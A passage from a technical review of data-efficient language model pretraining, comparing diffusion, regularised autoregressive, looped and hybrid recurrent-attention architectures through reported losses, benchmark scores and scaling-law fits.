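In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared three models with 0.6 billion parameters, each trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens: a standard autoregressive model, a masked diffusion model, and a model that had diffusion's random gaps in its input but still predicted the next token from left to right. The third model's loss curve was almost identical to the diffusion model's. It averaged 48.0% on six benchmarks, compared with 48.1% for the diffusion model and 46.8% for the standard model. The random gaps, which Gao and colleagues call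 token dropout, were enough to produce nearly the whole gain without any-order prediction.

Ordinary regularisation worked even better. Raising the autoregressive model's weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 brought its average score to 50.0%, and 10% dropout in the feed-forward blocks brought it to 51.3%. Both versions beat the diffusion model on all six benchmarks.

Gao and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with Ni and colleagues' failure to close the gap with dropout. The amount of text may explain the difference. Ni and colleagues had only one unique token per parameter, which makes overfitting more severe, while Gao and colleagues had five. Gao and colleagues also left the diffusion model's weight decay at 0.1, so they did not show what a well-regularised diffusion model could do.

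### Both models with strong weight decay

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* fills that gap with a comparison on 100 million unique tokens. The table gives the losses for three model sizes.

| Training recipe | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
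| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones by 0.14 to 0.30, as in the earlier studies. With strong weight decay, both kinds of model improve, and the autoregressive ones do slightly better. Much of diffusion's published advantage therefore came from the settings of the autoregressive baseline.

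The stronger comparison is slightly uneven. The researchers tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay together for the autoregressive models, so the improvement does not come from weight decay alone. The diffusion models got the same weight decay but kept their old learning rate, which was at most a fifth of the autoregressive models' rate. Retuning it might have improved them further. The autoregressive models' lead also shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as model size increases, so diffusion might overtake them in larger models.

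### Whether the two losses are comparable

An autoregressive model writes a text in only one order, so it assigns the text an exact probability. A diffusion model could fill in the six words of "The cat sat on the mat" one at a time in 720 orders, and the probability of the sentence depends on all of them. Its training loss is the average of the losses over random orders. As with ensembles, averaging the probabilities first and then computing the loss would never give a higher loss, so the published loss of a diffusion model is only an upper bound on its true loss.

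*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate an exact likelihood for diffusion models as people actually use them. In practice, most of these models choose which gap to fill by a fixed rule, such as taking the one where the model is most confident. Under such a rule, a given text can arise in only one order, so one can replay that order, reveal the true token at each step and add up the losses to get the likelihood. A different rule would give a different number.

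Turok and colleagues report bounds that exceed the exact losses by 0.04 to 0.09 for several small diffusion models on two standard text collections. That gap is about as large as the differences between the strongly regularised models in the table. A similar correction there would leave the autoregressive model still ahead or tied at 140 million parameters, the two about level at 257 million, and diffusion slightly ahead at 664 million. This calculation is rough because the correction comes from other models and other text, but it means the losses in the table don't show a clear winner.

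Benchmarks only partly avoid the problem. Many score a model by the likelihood it gives to each possible answer. Turok and colleagues found that using exact likelihoods raised the accuracy of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on all six tests they tried. Validation loss and accuracy can also move in different directions. In one of Ni and colleagues' autoregressive runs, the loss on correct answers rose as the model overfitted, but the loss on wrong answers rose faster, so the model still got better at telling them apart.

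Diffusion models seem to lose their large lead over a standard transformer when the transformer is well regularised, at least with models and datasets this small. Larger diffusion models may keep a slight advantage. The best evidence for a bigger advantage is Ni and colleagues' code experiment, but its autoregressive model had a weight decay of only 0.1, so nobody knows how a well-regularised one would have done.

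### Borrowing the noise

If random gaps in the training text are useful, an autoregressive model can be trained with them too. Masked-input regularisation (MIR), a method in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, computes the loss on each passage twice, once on the clean text and once on a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. The loss on the masked copy has a weight of 0.4. The model predicts the next token from left to right both times, so it generates text as usual after training. Each training step needs two passes through the network instead of one.

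When added to strong weight decay, MIR lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion, averaged over five runs. It also helped on code. The most striking benchmark gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where MIR raised the score from 45% to 55%, but the baseline score was worse than guessing.

To convert the improvement into data, the researchers fitted a new scaling law, SoftQ. Like the correction by Videau and colleagues, it lets the value of extra text depend on model size:

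L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the limit shifts from model size to data. When fitted to runs with 100 to 300 million unique tokens, SoftQ predicted the losses at 400 million with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the 2022 formula.

This law gives MIR a data multiplier of about 1.3 at 200 to 400 million tokens. The figure is an extrapolation, because it compares the limits for infinitely large models with and without MIR. The law's irreducible loss is about 0.31, far below the 1.69 and 1.82 in the two fits to the 2022 runs, so its predictions for much larger datasets are doubtful.

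Other kinds of noise may work better than gaps. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried several while training a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of text. All the methods change only the training examples.

| Change to the training examples | Lowest loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
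| Hide 15% of the tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% with random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the passages | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, mostly the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half and predict ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

Random tokens probably work better than gaps because the model must use context to work out which words are wrong. Shifting the target helped only when the next token remained the most frequent target. When all five distances were equally likely, the loss was 4.016, no better than the baseline. The methods can interfere with one another. Replacing 15% of the tokens while predicting ahead gave a loss of 3.995, perhaps because the noise destroyed the nearby context that the harder prediction depends on.

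The baseline is again the weak point, because its weight decay was 0.033, a third of the usual value. Hiding tokens lowered the loss by 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but in the run behind the earlier table, MIR lowered it by only 0.003 for a model of similar size with strong weight decay. Some of Chen and colleagues' other gains would probably also shrink against a baseline with strong weight decay. Random replacement and reversed text are the most important to test this way, since each did at least as well as hiding tokens.

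Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, combined the autoregressive and diffusion objectives in one transformer, extending the GPT-BERT method from the BabyLM Challenge. They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, repeating the text up to 128 times. At every level of repetition, some mixture was at least as good as either objective alone. For up to 16 epochs, they recommend giving about 1/64 of the training to diffusion. When text repeats more than 32 times, they recommend limiting autoregressive training to about 16 epochs and using diffusion for the rest.

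On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the best mixture of objectives scored 19.1 after 128 epochs and the purely autoregressive model scored 9.4. But the autoregressive model had overfitted long before then, and a developer would have stopped training it earlier. At 32 epochs the scores were much closer, at 23.9 and 22.0. All of these models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1.

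### The price in compute

Diffusion training takes more compute than autoregressive training, partly because only half of the tokens contribute to the loss on average, while an autoregressive model learns from every position. A diffusion model must also learn to predict text in many orders instead of one. A widely cited estimate is that it needs 16 times the compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss when text is plentiful. Turok and colleagues rescored the models behind that estimate with exact likelihoods and got about 9 times.

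Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to remeasure the compute gap in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. At 10²⁰ operations, diffusion needed 17.8 times as much compute as autoregressive training when judged by the bound, and 12.8 times as much when judged by exact likelihood. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, 12.8 times the compute means about 3.6 times as many tokens. Masked diffusion is therefore less data-efficient in a single pass over new text.

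A block diffusion model generates short blocks of text from left to right and uses diffusion only within each block. Combined with a network that handles finished and masked text in separate parts, block diffusion lowered the ratio to 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. But smaller blocks make the task more like ordinary next-token prediction, so they may also reduce diffusion's resistance to overfitting. Wang and colleagues did not repeat any text, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

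Ni and colleagues estimate that, when text is repeated, a diffusion model needs over 100 times the training compute of an autoregressive one to reach its best performance. In the comparison with strong weight decay, the two performed about equally well, but the autoregressive models trained for 16 or 32 epochs, while the diffusion recipe specified 500 or 800. MIR, by contrast, roughly doubles the compute for each step.

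Companies have adopted diffusion for another reason, its speed. A diffusion model can fill several gaps at once, and Kuleshov and colleagues report speeds of thousands of tokens per second. Google built its Gemma Diffusion model from an existing autoregressive model, and NVIDIA did the same for its Nemotron Diffusion family. Such models keep what the autoregressive models learned from trillions of tokens, so their success is little evidence of how well diffusion learns from scarce text.

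## Architectures that spend more computation on each token

Masked diffusion uses its extra computation to make many passes over the same text. Another approach is to use more computation for each prediction. A looped transformer does this by sending every token through some of its layers several times. Some looped models have outperformed standard models of the same size trained on twice as much text. However, the looped models were small relative to the amount of text they were trained on, whereas a developer short of text would be training a model that is large relative to the text available.

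### One block, several passes

Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, divide the network into three parts. Entry layers P turn the text x into lists of numbers, h₀. A core block F transforms these lists r times, with the same parameters each time. Exit layers G then turn the result into probabilities y for the next token:

h₀ = P(x), hᵢ = F(hᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r, y = G(hᵣ)

With r = 1 this is a standard transformer. Some designs have no separate entry or exit layers and repeat the whole stack.

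Suppose a passage says that Ann's coat is the same colour as Ben's hat, and that Ben's hat is red. To predict the colour of the coat, a model has to connect the coat with the hat and then the hat with red. In a standard transformer, two different layers may each have to learn how to follow such a link, whereas a looped transformer can learn this once and use it for both links.

For example, a model could have 16 layers of 50 million parameters each, with 4 entry layers, 8 core layers and 4 exit layers. Three passes through the core give 4 + 3 × 8 + 4 = 32 layer applications. The table leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

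| | Standard, 16 layers | Looped, r = 3 | Standard, 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 800 million | 800 million | 1.6 billion |
| Memory for parameters, at two bytes each | 1.6 GB | 1.6 GB | 3.2 GB |
| Layer applications per token | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Operations to read or write a token | 1.6 billion | 3.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Operations to train on a token | 4.8 billion | 9.6 billion | 9.6 billion |
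| Memory for earlier tokens | 1 unit | 2 units | 2 units |

The last row is the cache that attention uses to access earlier tokens, which normally needs separate entries for every layer application. The looped model needs as much compute and cache memory to run as the 32-layer model but stores half as many parameters. Because training it takes twice as much compute per token as training the 16-layer model, it saves training compute only if it needs fewer than half as many tokens, a data multiplier above 2.

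### Savings measured in tokens

Ekbote and colleagues measured how much training text the extra passes save. They trained standard models with about a billion parameters on 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, fitted a curve to the five losses, and used it to calculate how many tokens a standard model would need to match each looped one. At every budget, models with two passes needed fewer tokens than the curve predicted for a standard model with the same loss. Some two-pass models also had a lower loss than a standard model of the same size trained on at least twice as much text, so the data multiplier at those points was at least 2 regardless of the fitted curve.

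Looping also reduced the total compute needed to reach a given loss in heavily overtrained models. Across sizes from 100 million to a billion parameters, two-pass models trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute to reach the same loss than standard models trained on 160. For the largest size, that means 77 billion tokens instead of 155 billion. The second pass raised the operations per token by only about three quarters, because the output layer, which holds over a quarter of the parameters counted, ran only once. Four passes lowered the loss further, but by less per unit of extra compute.

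Ekbote and colleagues do not conclude that looping is more data-efficient in general. Fitting a curve with three constants to only five points leaves little room to check the fit. They also used the same learning rate for every model size and design, so part of the measured gain could come from a poorly tuned baseline, as Wen and colleagues found for new optimisers.

The gain almost disappears on small corpora. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* describes looped models trained for ten epochs on 10 or 100 million words, the limits of the BabyLM Challenge. Each model repeats a single layer 16 or 24 times. The scores are averages over three tests, which cover grammar, the properties of things, and predicting the last word of a passage.

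| Words | Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Best standard model | 28.7 million | 45.07 |
| 10 million | Looped, 16 passes | 27.6 million | 45.80 |
| 100 million | Best standard model | 1.22 billion | 63.47 |
| 100 million | Looped, 24 passes | 124 million | 61.92 |
| 100 million | Looped, 24 passes | 404 million | 63.93 |

The best standard model scored 18.4 points higher with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, the looped models' leads of 0.73 and 0.46 points match the gains expected from about 10% and about 6% more text. The larger looped model reaches its score with a third of the parameters, so the saving in parameters is much clearer than the saving in data.

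The same researchers also trained standard models for more epochs to match the looped models' compute, and the standard models' scores fell. This supports looping as a use for spare compute, but the weight decay was only 0.1, so a better-regularised standard model might have benefited from the extra epochs.

### Which penalty looping reduces

The scaling law explains why looping seems worth so much more text in one study than in the other. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, trained looped models at Meta with 0.3 to 1 billion active parameters (those used for a given token), on 100 to 500 billion tokens and with one to eight passes. They fitted a formula to more than 1,000 measured losses. For a model without experts it reduces to

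L = E + A/N_eff^0.20 + B/D^0.73, with N_eff = N + 0.37 · N_loop · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/1.40))

N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block, and N_eff is the size of the standard model that would perform equally well. The number of passes r appears only in the size penalty, so looping works like enlarging the model and leaves the data penalty unchanged.

A second pass through a block adds effective parameters equal to 19% of that block, and even endless passes add only 37%, while a separate copy would add 100%. Earlier formulas, which let the gain grow without limit, predicted new results less well. When the researchers fitted each formula to runs without experts and with up to eight passes, then predicted the losses at 16 passes, the typical error was 0.009 for the formula with a limit, 0.031 for a power law and 0.257 for a straight line.

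An improvement equivalent to enlarging the model can still look like better use of data. With these constants, a second pass in the one-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by about 0.024. After 100 billion tokens, the data penalty is about 0.11, and a standard model would need 1.4 times as much text for the same improvement. After 500 billion tokens, the data penalty is about 0.035, and the standard model would need about five times as much. The multiple grows because the standard model has come close to the limit set by its size, where even a large amount of extra text helps little, not because the looped model has become better at learning from text.

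The exact multipliers are doubtful because the data exponent of 0.73 is far above the range of 0.13 to 0.44 in the other fits compared earlier. But the pattern matches Ekbote and colleagues' observation that looping helps more consistently when there are more tokens per parameter. A developer with little text and plenty of memory could get the same kind of gain from a larger model, unless that model overfits.

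### Looped mixtures of experts

Looping and a mixture of experts complement each other because a token can go to different experts on each pass. If a model has eight times as many experts as a token uses in each pass, the limit on the effective gain rises from 37% of the repeated block to about two thirds. In practice, tokens mostly return to the same experts. Chen and colleagues at Meta found that a token reached only 1.7 times as many different experts over eight passes as in one.

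Their main gains concern parameters.

| Reported gain at equal training compute | What it saves | What it implies about data |
|---|---|---|
| With enough experts and no looping, 0.3 billion active parameters beat 1 billion in a model without experts | About two thirds of the active parameters | No saving, since the smaller model trained on more tokens |
| With four or more passes, 0.3 billion active parameters match 0.6 billion on reasoning | About half of the stored parameters | Not measured separately |
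| A looped model with 1.3 billion stored parameters matches one with 2.9 billion on reasoning | More than half of the stored parameters | Half the tokens, but model size changed too |

The last comparison is the largest, at about 1.5 × 10²² operations for each model. The looped model trained on about 3 trillion tokens and the larger model on about 6 trillion. With four passes, the looped model averaged 36.5% on two reasoning tests, one of them grade-school mathematics, and the larger model averaged 36.4%. The larger model might have scored almost as well after 3 trillion tokens, since its data penalty under the fitted law would already have been very small, so the looped model's use of half the tokens does not amount to a data multiplier of 2.

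### Reasoning and recall

The looped model matched the larger model on reasoning but not on knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, it scored 27.1%, compared with 39.8% for the larger model. Over all 14 tests, it averaged 46.7%, compared with 50.2% for the larger model.

Repeating a block adds no new parameters in which to store facts. Le and colleagues report a cleaner comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, who trained two models of the same depth on the same 250 billion tokens. One applied 12 layers twice, and the other had 24 separate layers. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3), but its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was worse (7.90 against 7.40). Its loss was therefore 0.065 higher, a larger difference than doubling the data makes at Chinchilla's scale.

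Which model looks more data-efficient therefore depends on the test. The looped model learned more from the same text on word problems, with half the parameters, but learned less as measured by loss, even though it did the same computation per token. The small-corpus results show a similar split. The looped model with 124 million parameters scored 80.1% on grammar, compared with 79.7% for the standard model with 1.22 billion. On the test of what properties things have, which depends more on remembered facts, the looped model scored lower, at 58.7% compared with 60.7%.

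### A better exponent, but not from looping

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the network can improve the scaling exponent for training compute. The researchers tuned each design separately and trained it at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, without repeating any text.

The improvement came from two changes. The first is a boundary operator, which rescales the lists of numbers passed between blocks and adds the output of the entry layers back in. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total, so later layers change the total less and less as it grows. Rescaling restores their influence. The second is model growth, in which training starts with two passes through the core and switches to four at least halfway through. Networks seem to learn simple patterns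 first, so the extra passes would be partly wasted early on.

The table gives the compute a standard transformer needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new design needs to reach it. The figures for shared weights are calculated from the published ratios between designs.

| Design | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper standard transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
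| Boundary operator, one pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator, two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Boundary operator, two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth to four passes, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth to four passes, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The second and third rows are the most informative about looping. Adding a second pass with shared weights changes the multiplier by only 1% or 2%, and at the smaller budget it makes the result slightly worse. Nearly all of the ordinary looped model's gain comes from the boundary operator, which works just as well without looping. Separate weights are better than shared ones by a roughly constant factor. Therefore, when text is plentiful and compute is the limit, looping by itself doesn't improve the exponent and gives little constant-factor gain.

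Growing the model helps within the tested range, but the benefit increases slowly with compute. The multiplier rises from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 2.7% per doubling. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested the trend with a grown model of 7.4 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They estimate a multiplier of 1.8 at that scale and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. For the standard transformer, however, both figures rely on an extrapolated curve rather than a trained model.

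The result also depends on careful tuning. With the standard transformer's settings, the model with the boundary operator lost its advantage in the exponent. This might explain why earlier studies found no such effect, or the effect might be easy to lose at scales where tuning takes a lot of compute.

Even if the trend holds, it concerns compute rather than data. The compute-optimal ratio was 5 tokens per parameter for the standard transformer and 7 to 8 for the grown models, so a developer who grew models would not necessarily use less text. The study does not show an improvement in the data exponent β, which is what would ease the limit that text places on scaling.

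### Unstable training and slower generation

Adding more passes eventually stops helping. In Ekbote and colleagues' smallest models, the benefit shrank with each doubling of the number of passes, and by 32 passes the loss had often begun to rise again or training had become unstable. The models that repeated one layer and were trained on small corpora did best with 16 passes and slightly worse with more.

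In *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how training fails by training models that ran a six-layer stack 6, 9 or 12 times. With nine passes, the loss stayed higher than with six for most of the first 2,000 training steps. With 12, it levelled off at a high value. Values inside the network grew with each pass, and the adjustments to the shared parameters swung widely early in training. Both problems are familiar from very deep networks and older recurrent ones.

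Their remedy makes the result of the previous pass available to every layer, not only the first. Each layer receives that result through attention, which limits how much it can enlarge the network's internal numbers. This version trained stably with 12 passes and added no parameters. In a model with 318 million parameters and six passes, it raised accuracy by 14.9% relative to the original looped design. Because both designs were looped, this comparison is not evidence that looping beats a standard transformer.

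Generation is slower because the passes run one after another. The parallel loop transformer avoids this by giving the second pass the first-pass result for the previous token, which is already available. All passes for the current token can then run at once, although the number of operations stays the same. The original version lost much of the benefit of looping. Ekbote and colleagues recovered it by rescaling the two inputs separately before mixing them. With two passes and a billion parameters, their version had a lower loss than ordinary looping at every budget they plotted, but with four passes it did worse than the best sequential design.

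The extra operations still require compute even when generation is faster. Meta's looped model with four passes used 1.5 times as much compute per token as the larger model it matched on reasoning. Running it with a single pass reduced its compute to 0.4 times that of the larger model, but its average score on the 14 tests fell from 46.7% to 36.6%.

### Refining a prediction by optimisation

Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, spend extra computation on refining each prediction in repeated steps. The network takes the context and a candidate prediction and outputs one number, the energy, which is low when the two fit. To predict a token, the model starts from random probabilities, calculates which small change to them would lower the energy most, makes that change and repeats.

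Gladstone and colleagues reported a scaling rate up to 35% higher than a standard transformer's as data, model size and other inputs grew. If this were a lasting improvement in the data exponent, the data multiplier would grow about fivefold with every hundredfold increase in text, far more than in any of the looping studies. But a model whose loss falls faster can still have a higher loss than the standard transformer. Their models also had at most 800 million parameters, and an exponent fitted over a short range is unreliable.

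The method also requires a lot of computation. Each refinement needs a forward pass to calculate the energy and a backward pass to find the best change, which together take about three times the operations of a forward pass alone. Training has to work back through all of these refinements, which adds more computation. None of the 2026 looping studies described here compared their models with an energy-based model, so they do not replicate the steeper slope.

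### Looping when the text repeats

With new text, adding separate layers is usually a better use of extra compute than looping existing ones. This changes when the text is repeated, because separate layers add parameters that can memorise it. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested looping on repeated text by training models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters for ten epochs on 100 million unique tokens.

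The researchers compared two ways of spending more compute: making an unlooped model larger and retuning its weight decay at every size, or keeping the size and weight decay fixed and adding passes. The larger models reached a loss of 3.40 at 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, and looping reached the same loss with 2.2 times less compute. The best number of passes rose from between one and two at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest.

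In a control experiment, each pass had its own weights. This model did as much computation as the looped model but did not beat the unlooped models with tuned weight decay, so the looped model's advantage came from sharing weights and not from depth alone. The best weight decay rose with model size but hardly changed with the number of passes. Both findings fit the researchers' hypothesis that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, regardless of how often it uses them.

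Looping thus works partly as regularisation when text is scarce, and in this experiment it needed less compute than weight decay to reach a given loss. The experiment used only one dataset size, and it does not show that looping can reach a lower loss than other methods when compute is unlimited. Ensembles have reached a much lower loss on the same amount of text from the same corpus, about 3.0 in Q Labs' competition, though with far more compute. Looping and ensembling can also be combined.

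## A large matched comparison of hybrid and transformer models

A recurrent layer applies the same update at each token, carrying forward a summary of the earlier text, whereas a looped transformer repeats its layers on each token. Hybrid models mix recurrent layers with attention layers, often to save memory and time on long texts. They may also need less training data. *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (March 2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that a hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched a similar transformer's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. Each model took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to train, some 17 times as many as in the largest looping comparison.

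### A memory of fixed size

An attention layer stores a separate entry for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead uses a fixed-size block of numbers called the state. In Olmo Hybrid, one recurrent layer's state takes up about 1 megabyte, while a full attention layer needs 512 megabytes after 32,000 tokens.

The recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give its update as

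Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ, yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The matrix Sₜ is the state after token t, and yₜ is the layer's output. From each token, the layer computes a key k, which serves as an address, a value v to store at that address, and a query q, which is the address to read from. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and are unrelated to the exponents of the scaling law. α sets how much of the whole state the layer keeps, and β sets how strongly it erases what it had stored under the current key.

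Reading the new state at the current key shows the effect. Because k has length one,

Sₜkₜ = αₜ(1 − 2βₜ)Sₜ₋₁kₜ + vₜ

At β = 0.5 the old content disappears and only v remains, while at β near 0 the layer adds v to the old content. Content stored under keys perpendicular to k only fades by the factor α. If a story says that Ann has the book and later that Ben has it, the layer can use "book" as the key to replace Ann with Ben and keep what it has stored about other objects.

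When β is near 1, the layer flips the sign of the old content before adding v. This is called a negative eigenvalue, and it is made possible by the factor of 2, which other hybrids such as Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear leave out. It lets a single update swap two stored items, as in a shell game.

A fixed-size state cannot hold an exact copy of a long text. Each key in Olmo Hybrid has 96 dimensions, so at most 96 keys can be mutually perpendicular, and with more keys than that, the stored entries interfere with each other. Merrill and colleagues tested recall by having small models look up one entry in a list of 128 random bits. A purely recurrent model got 68% right, where guessing gives 50%. A transformer got 96%, and a hybrid got 100%. When the models had to follow 128 updates to five variables, the transformer got 23%, about the level of guessing, while the recurrent and hybrid models got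 100%.

A few attention layers restore much of the recall. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters using Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet that gives each channel of the state its own rate of forgetting. Using attention in one layer out of four raised the score on one recall test from 30% to 65%.

### How closely the two large runs matched

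Olmo Hybrid's baseline is Olmo 3, Ai2's open transformer from late 2025, in which three quarters of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, so it has three of them for every attention layer. It has 7.0 billion parameters and Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion, and both trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Because they also trained at about the same speed, saving tokens saves compute too, which is not generally true of looping or masked diffusion.

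Reaching the same MMLU score with 49% fewer tokens corresponds to a data multiplier of 1.96. Reaching the same loss on Common Crawl text took 35% fewer tokens, a multiplier of 1.54. Across six other benchmarks, Merrill and colleagues found reductions of 19% to 58%, or multipliers of about 1.2 to 2.4.

All of these figures compare models trained on different data. In its announcement, Ai2 calls the comparison controlled but also says that the hybrid used "the improved data mix from Olmo 3 32B", a larger model. According to the technical report's appendix, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used a different mix, and the two runs lowered the learning rate on different schedules. Better text can raise data efficiency without a change in architecture, so part of the multiplier may come from the data.

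In preliminary runs, Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on the older data mix and saw similar trends early in training. The data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but they don't report a token saving for those runs. The choice of documents probably affects a test of academic knowledge more than loss on ordinary web text, so the 35% figure is probably the more reliable of the two.

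### Small models on identical data

The smaller experiments don't have this problem. Merrill and colleagues trained transformers and hybrids at seven nominal sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, all on the newer mix with the same optimiser settings. They measured the loss at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 points for each architecture. They then fitted the 2022 formula twice, first with all five constants free and then with both architectures sharing an exponent of 0.22.

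| Constant | Transformer, free fit | Hybrid, free fit | Transformer, shared exponents | Hybrid, shared exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.65 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| A | 108.8 | 71.1 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| α | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| B | 83.5 | 81.7 | 94.9 | 83.7 |
| β | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The free fit is too uncertain to show a difference in any single constant. With shared exponents, the hybrid's B is clearly lower, which Merrill and colleagues treat as their most robust evidence of better data efficiency. Taken alone, the lower B would mean a constant multiplier of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or 1.77.

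But that calculation requires equal values of E, and the hybrid's E is 0.03 higher. At 7 billion parameters and 5.9 trillion tokens, the higher E cancels the gain, and the constants give both architectures a loss of about 2.15. The free fit puts the hybrid's loss about 0.02 lower at that scale, which is equivalent to roughly doubling data efficiency. Both fits use the same 70 measurements, but the one that implies no gain is statistically firmer.

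The full-size models' final losses differed by 0.03, which agrees better with the free fit. However, the models trained on different text, and the newer mix may account for some of the gap. The free fit also missed the loss of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 0.03, as much as the whole difference between the architectures.

The projection that token savings grow from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion also has little relevance to real training runs of large models. It compares the tokens each model would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the small experiments. At 70 billion parameters, a transformer would reach that loss after 9.0 billion tokens and a hybrid after 4.8 billion. Even the transformer's total is only about one token for every eight parameters, and nobody trains a model of that size on so little data.

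| Result | Training data | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 7 billion parameters | Different mixes | 1.96 |
| Common Crawl loss, 7 billion parameters | Different mixes | 1.54 |
| Six other benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | Different mixes | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Projection for 1 billion parameters | Same mix | 1.32 (95% interval 0.67 to 4.02) |
| Projection for 3 billion parameters | Same mix | 1.57 (1.11 to 2.50) |
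| Projection for 70 billion parameters | Same mix | 1.89 (0.71 to 5.81) |

Of the six model sizes in the projection, only 3 billion has an interval that excludes 1. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the resampling used to compute them treats the five points at each size as independent, even though they come from a single training run.

The small models' results on benchmark text also give some reason for caution, because the hybrid's lead over the transformer shrank from 0.078 bits per byte at the smallest size to 0.013 at the largest. The hybrids also had 16% to 41% more parameters than transformers of the same nominal size. The scaling-law fits account for this difference, but this comparison does not.

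### From expressivity to data efficiency

Merrill and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a gain. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits it to a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no such network can follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, a recurrent model, can do this but lacks exact recall. A hybrid can solve problems that neither can, such as following swaps among several pointers and then looking up the list entry that one of them points to. With 128 swaps and 128 entries, the trained hybrid was 100% accurate, compared with 54% for the transformer and 64% for the recurrent model.

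To get from there to data, they treat language modelling as a very large number of separate tasks. Some tasks come up far more often than others, and a model learns each one after seeing enough relevant tokens. An architecture can express a task compactly or it can't. If it can't, it has to memorise a table of common cases, which takes more examples. Let ε be the share of tasks that the architecture cannot express, T the number of relevant tokens that an expressible task requires, and T′ the larger number for the others. If both kinds reduce the loss equally once learned, then

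B ∝ (1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β

where β is the data exponent of the scaling law. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B. The exponent stays the same, so the theory predicts a constant gain at best.

The derivation is sound, but nobody has measured ε. The transformer's B is 13% higher than the hybrid's in the fit with shared exponents. If the hybrid could express every task, and the transformer needed ten times as many tokens for the tasks it can't express, those tasks would have to make up a fifth of all tasks in ordinary text to explain this gap. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens, the share would still be about 8%. Long chains of swaps are surely rarer than that in web pages, although there may be other kinds of tasks that a transformer can't express.

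An experiment in the same report provides direct evidence on this step. Removing negative eigenvalues cut the small hybrid's accuracy at following 128 updates in the synthetic test from 100% to 36%, but it made almost no difference to how well the language models learned from real text. At the largest size, the error on benchmark text was 0.667 bits per byte without negative eigenvalues and 0.669 with them.

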